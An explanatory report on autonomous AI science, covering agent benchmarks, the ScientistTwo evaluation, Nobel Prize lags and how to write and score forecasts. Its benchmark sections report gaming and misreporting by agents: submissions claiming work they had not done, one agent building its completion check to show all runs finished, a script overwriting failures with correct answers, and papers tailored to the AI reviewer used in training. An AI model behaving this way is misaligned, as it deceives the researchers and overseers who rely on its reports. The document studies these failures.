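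| Rentosertib, for lung scarring | Phase 3 trial in 320 patients | September 2026 to December 2029 (planned) | Rare side effects and long-term benefit |

The slower of the two Lean checks could run about 60,000 times before the rentosertib trial produces results. The check needs a computer with around 100 gigabytes of memory, which rents for roughly a dollar an hour. At an assumed $50,000 per patient, the trial would cost $16 million to test one drug.

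The difference matters most when a system searches by generating many candidates:

expected cost of a success = (cost of making a candidate + cost of testing it) ÷ share of candidates that are right

If each candidate costs $10 to make and one in 10,000 is right, a success costs an average of $110,000 with a $1 test and about $160 billion with a $16 million test. Drug companies therefore first discard nearly all their candidates using cheaper tests in cells and animals, but those tests are often wrong. In this example, a test that passes 5% of bad candidates would let through about 500 of them for each good one. A sound Lean kernel would let through none, so a mathematical system can make thousands of bad attempts and lose only computing time.

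In biology, results can be slow to check even when AI agents do the search quickly. In September about 950 Claude agents searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Torres (2026) reports in *AGMAI advisory group, Millennium Problems for biology, autonomous research pipelines* that people did all the laboratory work and still had not worked out what the system does. Sam Rodriques of FutureHouse has tried to make checking easier by publishing twelve "Millennium Problems for biology" with answers that a standard laboratory can check within days to weeks.

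AI agents can also produce theoretical work faster than people can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a short statement of scope, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make real, correct and useful progress without stopping. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months, so nobody yet knows how much of the work is correct.

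Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would end in superintelligence. They argue, however, that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. If they are right about the chasm, the three proofs are a poor guide to how well the same models would do on research whose answers a program can't check.

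### Fifteen open problems from national laboratories

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 resulting problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry, and all can be done on a computer. In some, the agent has to find a method that beats an existing one. About half are exploratory, and the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question. One example is finding the conditions under which a theory of plasmas stops predicting correctly.

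Nine agents attempted every problem, which gave 135 submissions. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a list of every condition the new paper had to meet. Agents had internet access and no time limit, and an agent that stopped early could resume up to five times. Attempts took just over 14 hours on average.

A valid submission had to be honest, complete and good enough for the scientist who had proposed the problem. None was.

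| Agent | Passed the integrity check | Complete | Met the scientist's standard | Share of the scientists' individual conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 1 | 0 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Six others | 0 of 90 | 0 | 0 | 44–71% |

The zeros are partly due to a strict rule under which missing a single condition meant failure. An agent that met each of 40 conditions 95% of the time would meet all 40 in about 13% of its papers. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions, GPT-6 Astra reached the scientists' standard on 4 of the 15 problems. Many submissions also failed because they lacked paperwork, such as a time-stamped plan. More seriously, 83 of the 135 submissions missed scientific targets. Some of those targets may be impossible for anyone to meet, since no human had attempted the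 problems.

Of the submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 of them the paper did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts to find out why. In 58 of them the agent had judged its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments off its schedule and then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs as complete. In 34 attempts the agent noticed that it had fallen short and reported this in its paper instead of trying another approach.

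*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers by hand from 18 of the submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run, rather than being made up. A simple search of the files for each number would miss most of these errors, because the number is there.

The pass rate also depends on the judge. The scientists had approved the conditions, but GPT-6 Astra, which also scored highest in the test, did the grading. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model regrade 30 submissions, it ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many submissions. For comparison with human papers, the same article cites an analysis of roughly 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers.

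### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), an account of a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, describes another experiment, which gave the agents more freedom. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. People supplied hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly on small language models, so that anyone could check a result by running the code.

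The agents were often honest about failure. They reported support for their main hypothesis in only 22.6% of the studies, and 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents openly corrected themselves before they published. They were worse at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed, which is a basic statistical mistake.

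One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In a test, referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those papers described the weakness. Running the code worked much better. While the referees were offline, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious fault in each. One script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer.

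New ideas were scarcer. Continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones, was the agents' largest subject. Ahmad's group compared 125 of these studies with 166 human papers from major conferences:

| | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

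The comparison is harsh on the agents, because conferences had selected the human papers, while the agents' studies had not been screened for novelty. A second comparison used 202 agent studies and matched human preprints, with two AI models as judges. The agents scored about 2 points higher for rigour on a 10-point scale and 0.4 lower for novelty. Their overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

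### From Sakana's AI Scientist to Google's ScientistTwo

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, the first well-known system to go from idea to finished paper. According to King, it generated an idea, ran the code, analysed the results, wrote a manuscript and simulated peer review. An independent evaluation cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that its manuscripts contained invented numbers and conclusions that its experiments did not support.

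Other early attempts also did poorly. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports on six agents that tried to take four machine-learning ideas through the whole research process. Three failed, and the fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a venue for AI-generated research. An older estimate put the success rate on complete projects at about 1%. All these figures are for models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

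Google's ScientistTwo seems to do far better. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave it 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences, along with each paper's code. The system looks for weaknesses in the published method, proposes improvements and tries them on a small part of the benchmark, then runs the promising ones on all of it. It removes components one at a time to see which matter, and drafts a paper. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises the draft, and ScientistTwo runs further experiments in response.

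ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, because a few very large gains raised the average. The gains may also be somewhat inflated because the system keeps the best of many ideas. Nam and colleagues reran the code of 49 papers and reproduced every reported score, so those scores were not invented, though some could still be due to chance.

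No human reviewed the papers in the main evaluation. Two AI reviewers did, and ScientistTwo had used one of them to improve its drafts.

| Papers | Accepted by ScholarPeer, which ScientistTwo had used | Accepted by Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which it had not |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo (86) | 92% | 72% |
| Human, NeurIPS 2025 (38) | 66% | 76% |
| Human, ICML 2026 spotlights (64) | 80% | 97% |
| Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 (3) | 0% | 0% |

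ScientistTwo has a clear lead only when ScholarPeer, the reviewer it practised on, judges the papers. On the 49 problems from ICML, a second round of revision raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 80% to 94%, while the other reviewer's fell from 73% to 69%. The drop is only two papers, but it suggests that the extra round tailored the papers to ScholarPeer without improving the research. The table also leaves out the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo failed.

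In *Into the Unknown*, the most common reason for failing the integrity check was a mismatch between paper and code. Without a correction step, 11 of 50 ScientistTwo papers also described a method that differed from the code. With the step, all 49 papers matched. Better software around a model can evidently remove some of these faults.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

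On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason to distrust evaluations like ScientistTwo's, where AI reviewers grade AI-written papers.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Who chose the problem | Was there a score? | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
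| The three proofs | People | Yes, valid or not | Lean | Proved |
| ScientistTwo | People, who supplied code and a benchmark | Yes | AI reviewers | 86 of 107 improved |
| *Into the Unknown* | People | For some problems | An AI model with the scientists' conditions, the code and the logs | 0 of 135 valid |
| 936 agents | Agents, within topics that people set | No common one | AI models and the study's authors | Good checking, few new methods |
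| Epoch AI | People | No automatic one | People | No model met the standard |

The pattern fits the argument of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan fairly well. Agents did best where they could use a score to check whether an idea had worked, since they could try many ideas and keep the best. They tended to stop too early when they had to decide for themselves whether the work was finished.

AI judges could be strict too. *Into the Unknown* and ScientistTwo both used AI judges but reached opposite results. The judge in *Into the Unknown* had a scientist's list of conditions and could compare the paper with the code and logs, while ScientistTwo's reviewers assessed the finished paper. There was a similar, smaller-scale result at the agents' journal, where reading the code exposed faults that text-only referees could not reliably identify.

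Agents don't always stop too early. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents that chose a question about quantum spins in diamond, derived an answer and tested it on physical equipment. The first experiment agreed with their prediction, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had drifted. The agents called the result inconclusive and changed the procedure without relaxing their criteria, which the second experiment met. The agents could stop or redirect one another's investigations, which may have helped. The system's developer reported this single success without a failure rate.

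Open-ended performance is also improving quickly. On *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 met 60% of the individual integrity conditions and 67% of the scientists' own conditions. Its successor, Opus 5.5, met 90% and 80% respectively. Kapoor and his co-authors could still be right that the chasm is growing, if performance on verifiable tasks is improving even faster, but these figures are not evidence that open-ended research has stalled.

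Two experiments would show how much of ScientistTwo's success comes from its design and how much from the way Google tested it. Lee and colleagues have released their 15 problems, so Google could run ScientistTwo on them under the same rules. Google could also give human reviewers the 86 papers mixed with the human papers they build on, including the code but without saying which are which.

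## How well a Nobel Prize measures machine discovery

The Nobel Prize is a poor way to detect a great machine discovery, though forecasters commonly call such a discovery "Nobel-worthy". Only people and organisations can win the prize, there is none for mathematics, and the committees now often wait more than 20 years before honouring a discovery. These are practical reasons to treat the prize only as a symbolic target, which is what Kitano calls it.

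### Who can win, and for what

Alfred Nobel's will of 1895 founded prizes for physics, chemistry, physiology or medicine, literature and peace. Sweden's central bank added one for economics in 1968. There is no prize for mathematics, so the three proofs of autumn 2026 have no obvious category, although a committee might count the Navier–Stokes result as physics because the equations describe real fluids.

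Under the Nobel Foundation's statutes, a prize can go to at most three people and cover at most two pieces of work. The committees can't consider work by someone who has died. Each awarding body decides whether an institution may win. According to the Nobel Foundation's count, only the peace prize had gone to organisations up to 2024.

A committee that wanted to honour a machine's discovery could give the prize to the people who built the machine, or to their company as an institution. Awarding it to the machine itself would probably require a change to the statutes, which refer to work by "persons". The Foundation's board can adopt a change only with at least three of the five votes held by the four awarding bodies. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the physics and chemistry prizes, has two of those votes, so it would need the support of one other body.

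A Nobel Prize can go to at most three people, but dozens of engineers may deserve credit for an AI system built by a company. John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, suggests in Scientific American that the limit may even skew which research wins, if a committee can't identify three people responsible for a result.

Kitano's completion test, in which someone warns the committee that a candidate may be a machine, is hard to observe because Nobel nominations are secret. The Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences* give the right to nominate to members of the Academy, past laureates, Nordic professors and others whom the Academy invites. Nobody can apply on their own behalf. The awarding bodies keep nominations and expert opinions closed for at least 50 years and leave any disagreement out of the record. If the committee dealt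 privately with a warning in 2050, historians might not read about it until 2100.

### What the 2024 prizes rewarded

Two of the 2024 prizes involved AI, but neither was for a discovery a machine had made on its own. The physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for their early discoveries about how machines can learn using artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. In 1982 Hopfield described a network that could store patterns and recover a complete pattern from a damaged copy. Hinton and others built on it in the 1980s to make a network that learned the typical features of the examples it was given.

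Half of the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold. This is the harder case, because the program itself predicted the protein shapes, many of which were new to science. But people designed the network, selected its training data and chose the question, which biologists had been asking for decades. AlphaFold doesn't decide which protein to study or what to do with a prediction. Scientific American describes both awards as recognition for the advances behind AI systems rather than for advances the systems made.

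Someone who bet in 2016 that "AI will win a Nobel Prize" could have claimed to have won in 2024, when people who built AI systems received prizes. To settle the claim, the terms of the bet would have needed to specify whether a prize for the builders counts.

### How long the prize takes

The prize lag, the number of years between a discovery and its prize, has grown a great deal. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, compared early prizes with more recent ones:

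| | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize within 10 years, before 1940 | 61% | 48% | 45% |
| Prize within 10 years, after 1985 | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Prize after more than 20 years, before 1940 | 11% | 15% | 24% |
| Prize after more than 20 years, after 1985 | 60% | 52% | 49% |

Becattini and colleagues fitted curves in which the lag between discovery and prize grows by about 1.2% a year in physics and 0.8% in chemistry and medicine. At those rates it doubles in about 58 and 87 years respectively. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* (2023) gives more recent figures in line with the trend, with average lags over the previous decade of 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine.

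Some published averages are much shorter, and a forecaster who used them would be too optimistic. *Women and the Nobel Prize in the sciences* (2026) puts the average at 15 years, and *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) cites around 12 years for physics. These averages are probably shorter because they include the early twentieth century, when prizes came quickly.

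Becattini and colleagues attribute the delay to groundbreaking discoveries, which they think have become rarer, so committees reach further back to find winners. Yian Yin of Cornell University mentions the opposite possibility, that breakthroughs have become more common and a queue has formed. If so, successful AI scientists would make the queue longer. Each of the three science prizes can honour at most two works a year, which limits the total to six discoveries a year, or 144 from 2027 to 2050. A machine that makes major discoveries continuously, as Kitano wants, could fill all those places by itself.

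Santo Fortunato, one of Becattini's co-authors, points out that the most spectacular discoveries still win a Nobel quickly. The gene-editing tool CRISPR took eight years, and AlphaFold took three, counting from the 2021 paper on its prize-winning version. Hopfield waited 42 years for his prize, which was announced the day before AlphaFold's.

### A discovery by 2050 and a prize by 2050

Because of the lag, a Nobel-level discovery by 2050 is a different event from a Nobel Prize by 2050, and a much likelier one. The chance of a prize by year *T* adds up the chances for every year *t* in which the discovery might happen:

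P(prize by *T*) = Σ P(discovery in *t*) × P(lag ≤ *T* − *t*)

Suppose a machine's first Nobel-level discovery could come in 2030, 2035 or 2040, with the chances below, and there is a 20% chance that it does not come by 2050. All the figures are illustrative.

| Discovery in | Chance | Years left until 2050 | Chance that the lag is short enough | Chance of discovery and prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
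| 2030 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.135 |
| 2035 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| 2040 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| Total | 0.80 | | | 0.255 |

The discovery has an 80% chance of happening, but the chance of the prize is only about 26%. Using measured lags between discovery and prize gives almost the same answer. Becattini and colleagues' figures for prizes after 1985 give the chances of a prize within 10 and 20 years of a discovery, and the midpoint is a reasonable guess for 15 years. With these lags and the same discovery chances, the chance of the prize is 23% in physics, 28% in chemistry and 26% in medicine.

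Those results are probably too high for a typical discovery. Lags have lengthened since the data were collected, and the data cover only discoveries that won, while many of equal merit never do. If half of all such discoveries eventually win, the 26% falls to about 13%. It would be much lower still if the prize had to name the machine rather than its builders. The figure would be higher for a discovery as spectacular as AlphaFold, because with a three-year lag, a discovery in any of the three years would win in time.

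The absence of a prize would also be weak evidence that no machine had made the discovery. In the example, if 2050 ends without a prize, the probability that a machine has made the discovery falls only from 80% to (0.80 − 0.255) ÷ (1 − 0.255), or 73%.

The same arithmetic applies to Sam Rodriques's forecast of a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. Even if a machine makes one in 2030, the measured lags between discovery and prize imply a 40% to 51% chance of a prize by 2050, depending on the field.

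### Faster measures of importance

A forecaster who can't wait for a Nobel Prize needs other evidence that a discovery is important. Several kinds are available, but a determined company could game any of them.

| Measure | What it measures | How soon | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordén's three criteria | Usefulness, impact and new understanding, in the opinion of judges | Some years, because impact takes time | Choose friendly judges |
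| Earlier prizes | Reputation among senior scientists | From a year to decades before a Nobel | Lobby for a prize, or pay for a new one |
| Citations | Attention from other researchers | A few years | Have AI agents write papers that cite the work |
| Blind comparison with prize-winning work | Experts' opinion of the result itself | Months | Pick weak rivals, or write a flattering summary |
| The 1911 test | Ability to repeat a great theoretical advance | As soon as somebody assembles clean training data | Let in later knowledge, or drop hints |

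Bengt Nordén, the former chair of the chemistry committee, told Scientific American that a Nobel discovery must be useful, have a rich impact and open a door to further understanding. These criteria work well for extreme cases but are hard to apply to the results of 2026. The proof that VP ≠ VNP may lead to further understanding in computer science, but it has no obvious use yet. Rentosertib will be useful if it is approved, but one more drug target for scarred lungs may not lead to much new understanding. The criteria also don't cover who made the discovery, so a judge would need the seven-stage record too.

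Some prizes have a reputation for going to future Nobel laureates. The best known in medicine is the Lasker Award, which Hassabis and Jumper won in 2023 for AlphaFold. They won the Nobel a year later, so using the Lasker instead would have saved a forecaster very little time, but an earlier prize could save decades when the Nobel is slow. Like the Nobel, these prizes go to people. There are also so many of them that a company could win an obscure one and call it a precursor, so a bet should name in advance the prizes that count.

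Citations are quicker to collect but less reliable. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* reports that laureates of 1901–1945 tended to reach their highest citation ranking around the year of the prize, and examines why citations later became worse at predicting winners. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025) looks for breakthroughs in the network of citations between papers, using Nobel-winning papers as its examples. A measure based on those examples partly reflects the Nobel committees' tastes. Citations have also become very easy to manufacture. If every study by the 936 AI scientists had cited the same paper, that paper would have gained more than 900 citations in twelve weeks.

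A blind comparison comes closest to testing whether a result is of Nobel quality. Historians of science could write one-page accounts of the machine's result and of several prize-winning ones, including only what people knew a year after each was published. Experts would then say which of two results was more important. They would recognise CRISPR at once, so the organisers should choose less famous prizes and add some work that was nominated but never won. The Nobel archives contain many examples from before the mid-1970s. If the machine's result were as good as the prize-winning ones, experts would prefer it to them about half the time. The panel would need to be fairly large, because even 14 preferences out of 40 for the machine's result would be compatible with equal merit.

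### Hassabis's 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed a test of ability that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a new result. Developers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, a theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he expects AGI, or artificial general intelligence, within two to three years.

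Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, had already worked out how such a test might run, using Einstein's earlier theory of special relativity as their example. A committee reviews the developers' training method before revealing which breakthrough the system must reproduce. The system trains on everything known before that breakthrough and receives the questions that puzzled scientists at the time. It can ask for experiments, and a separate team supplies the results if the experiments were possible in that period. The run ends when the system gives an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or goes further.

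The wording of a question can give away most of the answer, as when a physicist asks how gravity could be the same thing as curved space. Benrimoh and colleagues would not let the system know that an answer exists. Developers do know, however, and could adjust a system until it succeeded, or run it a thousand times and report the best attempt. Keeping the choice of breakthrough secret until the training method is fixed, and counting every run, would prevent much of this. Hassabis has named his breakthrough in public, which makes his version of the test easier to game.

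Getting clean training data is the main practical obstacle. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English texts from 1700 to 1913. They had to remove library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions from the scanned books, and they say that removing every trace of later knowledge is still difficult. They cite another model, with a cutoff of 1930, that could name the American president in 1936. Training a model to follow instructions can also introduce later knowledge, because modern people or AI systems usually write the examples. Luo and colleagues therefore built the answers in their examples almost entirely from words in the old documents.

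There is also too little text to train on. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens after cleaning their data, a tiny fraction of what leading models train on. Only 0.13% came from their collection of scientific papers, and none of the text was in German, the language of much of the physics that Einstein read. The model scored 28% on a set of hard school science questions, where guessing would score about 25% and a smaller modern model scored 52%. A system trained this way could fail Hassabis's test for lack of text, even if the same design could pass with more. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that failure wouldn't prove a system incapable of great discoveries.

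A more recent cutoff would help. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024. A model trained only on text up to 2011 could try to invent CRISPR gene editing, which researchers reported in 2012. It would have far more training text, and CRISPR gene editing won a Nobel Prize, unlike general relativity. Einstein's prize was mainly for explaining how light knocks electrons out of metal.

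Benrimoh and colleagues' test also excludes breakthroughs that came from chance, such as penicillin, or from exhaustive search. The discovery of penicillin won a Nobel Prize, and Kitano expects machines to succeed by searching on an enormous scale. An AI scientist could therefore meet his challenge and still fail the test.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Hassabis's company, predicts that language models will fail the 1911 test. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by spotting patterns, and could not have deduced its starting assumptions because deduction has to start from assumptions. On this account, Einstein had to make a leap to reach them. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly work out the consequences once it had the assumptions, but has no mechanism for the leap. A language model that passed the test without hints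 or leaks would refute this. The autumn's proofs don't, because each one derives a theorem from axioms that mathematicians already accept.

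## How to write and score forecasts of autonomous discovery

Zahavy's prediction that language models will fail the 1911 test has no deadline. A later model might still pass, so no number of failures could confirm the prediction. Many promises about autonomous discovery are worse, because people could argue forever about whether they had come true. A forecaster can repair them by writing a question that supplies the missing terms, assigning it a probability, and scoring that probability when the answer is known.

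### From promise to question

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast event has happened. For a discovery by a machine, they should include a date, a limit on human help, a standard of evidence and a named judge. Sam Rodriques's forecast of a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest" has only the date. One way to complete it is:

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
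| Question | Will an AI scientist make a discovery of Nobel quality in physics, chemistry, biology or medicine by 31 December 2030? |
| Date | The developer must publish the result by 31 December 2030. Outside confirmation may arrive until 31 December 2032. |
| Human help | People may choose a field as broad as "eye disease", buy materials, make repairs, stop unsafe work and carry out steps that the machine has specified. The machine must propose the hypothesis, design the experiments, analyse the results and choose each next step. People may intervene in these scientific decisions at most ten times and must log each occasion. Building the system beforehand does not count as help unless the builders put the answer into it. |
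| Evidence | The developer releases the data and a log of every run, including failures. A laboratory with no financial tie to the developer obtains the main result again. |
| Importance | Forty specialists each compare an account of the result with an account of a less famous prize-winning discovery. At least 14 prefer the machine's. |
| Judges | Three people with no stake in the outcome, whose names appear in the question before anyone forecasts. Two votes decide. Named substitutes replace any judge who withdraws. |
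| Otherwise | The answer is no, even if the discovery is real but the developer keeps the log secret. |

The two extra years leave time for outside checks, since a discovery announced in December 2030 could not pass any by the end of that month. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) notes that the papers on FutureHouse's Robin and Google's Co-Scientist spent 12 to 14 months in review alone.

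The threshold of 14 allows for chance variation in the specialists' choices. A machine result as good as the prize-winning ones would pass about 98% of the time, while one that specialists preferred only a quarter of the time would pass about 10% of the time.

The writer of a question should test its wording on past cases before opening it. AlphaFold does not qualify under this wording because people chose its question and it ran no experiments. Rentosertib does not qualify because people planned the trials. The three proofs of autumn 2026 are outside the listed subjects. Adam is the most useful test because its builders wrote the method it used to match genes to enzymes, and someone could argue that this amounted to supplying the hypothesis. The sentence about building the system beforehand is meant to settle such cases.

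Strict terms can exclude real candidates. If a real candidate had an independent 70% chance of passing each of five conditions, it would pass all five only 17% of the time. Forecasters would then learn very little from a bare "no", so the judges should publish which conditions the best candidate failed.

### What the platforms ask

Metaculus and Manifold host most of the public questions on this subject. Metaculus scores thousands of forecasters and combines their predictions, according to its *FAQ*. On Manifold, people trade with play money, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability.

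The market closest to the example is Manifold's *AI*, on whether AI will make a major scientific discovery by 2030. Its price was 86% in September 2025. The terms amount to one sentence, which excludes "some obscure theorem", requires work worthy of a Nobel Prize and doesn't mention human help. In the comments, traders argued that AlphaFold might already qualify and asked the market's creator to explain why it did not. The price therefore partly reflects how traders expect the creator to interpret the terms.

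A much more careful market is Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, which stood at 11% in March 2026. Judges will look at the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026. A paper counts if someone could condense the human contribution into fewer than ten short instructions, and the answer is yes if ten papers count. This is an unusually good limit on human help, and the number in the example above comes from it. The market's creator has also bet $1,000 on "no" and intends to trade, so leaving the decision to three judges makes sense. But only one of them is named on the page, and the terms don't include a method for choosing the top 20 papers.

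A single mistake can make a question useless even when its criteria are detailed. Manifold's *Will an AI agent autonomously perform peer-review-quality LHC particle physics analysis* concerns data from the particle collider near Geneva. Its terms list what the agent must do and which earlier work it may not see, and they require one in three of its runs to pass peer review. But they also make the market resolve "no" if the agent succeeds. A trader who expected success would bet "yes" after reading only the title and "no" after reading the terms, so the price of 55% in February 2026, when only three people had traded, can't be interpreted.

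OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how much the wording matters, because forecasters had already written several questions about the Millennium Prize problems:

- LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by a panel that makes regular forecasts about AI, asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one. The proof meets that wording on either side's account of where the method came from.
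- Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires independence and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The proof still has to appear in one, and Buckmaster's complaint gives anyone who wants to dispute the independence an argument.
- Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that the Clay Institute has officially accepted.

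Resolution through a Clay prize may take a long time or never happen. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not seek the prize and that several mathematicians coordinated the agents without contributing as subject experts. The word "independently" does not make clear whether such help is allowed. Credit can vary even within a single article. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline, but its summary begins "Mathematicians at OpenAI showed".

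Forecasts of an AI winning a Nobel Prize differ widely. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) had a median of December 2045 in one reading from 2025, meaning that forecasters saw an even chance of the prize by then. The median was June 2039 in July 2025 and December 2041 by that November. Only about 70 people had forecast, so a few of them could move the median by years. In October 2025, a related market listed on Manifold's *What will be true about the 2025 Nobel Prize Laureates?* put the chance of an AI getting a Nobel Prize before 2050 at 29%, whereas the Metaculus medians all imply a chance above 50%.

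Forecasters have misjudged the date of a Nobel Prize before. On the Metaculus question *When will a Nobel Prize be awarded for COVID19-related accomplishments?* (citizen, 2021), the median of 30 forecasters was August 2027, but the prize came in October 2023. They may have relied too much on the usual delay between a discovery and its prize, which is a poor guide to spectacular discoveries.

FutureSearch has forecast when the company Discovery Loop will make its first recognised discovery outside machine learning and computer systems. To count, the discovery must be peer reviewed or independently validated, and the company must receive the kind of credit that an author would. FutureSearch puts the chance at 10% by June 2028 and 50% by February 2030, with a 10% chance that the discovery will not come by the end of 2036. It thinks the company is unlikely to make a medical breakthrough as large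 as AlphaFold by the end of 2028, because in October the company had four founders from machine learning and no biologists.

| Question | Human help | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: major discovery by 2030 | No limit | Work worthy of a Nobel | 86% (September 2025) |
| Manifold: half of the top AI papers autonomous | Fewer than ten short instructions | Three judges' reading of 20 papers | 11% (March 2026) |
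| Manifold: collider analysis by December 2029 | No earlier code for the same task | Peer review of one run in three | 55%, meaning unclear (February 2026) |
| Metaculus: Millennium problem | AI "operating independently" | Peer-reviewed journal | 50% by December 2033 (January 2025) |
| LEAP: Millennium problem by 2040 | AI may only "substantially assist" | A solution | 60%, median expert (2025) |
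| Manifold: AI gets a Nobel before 2050 | Prize for builders evidently not enough | The prize | 29% (October 2025) |
| Metaculus: first Nobel for an AI | Prize for builders evidently not enough | The prize | 50% by December 2041 (November 2025) |
| FutureSearch: Discovery Loop's first discovery in another field | Author-level credit for the company | Peer review or independent validation | 50% by February 2030 (November 2026) |

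"Evidently" in the table is an inference. Both questions stayed open after the 2024 prize for AlphaFold's builders.

### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. People write it with different signs, and in this version lower is again better:

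logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Suppose Ana gives a 0.9 chance that the example question will resolve "yes", and Ben gives 0.3.

| | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Logarithmic if yes | Logarithmic if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Ben, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both scores reward honesty. If the true chance is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the average Brier score is:

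*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Only the second term depends on what the forecaster states, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome would instead encourage forecasters to exaggerate. Someone who believes 70% and states it would have an average distance of 0.42, but could cut it to 0.30 by stating 100%.

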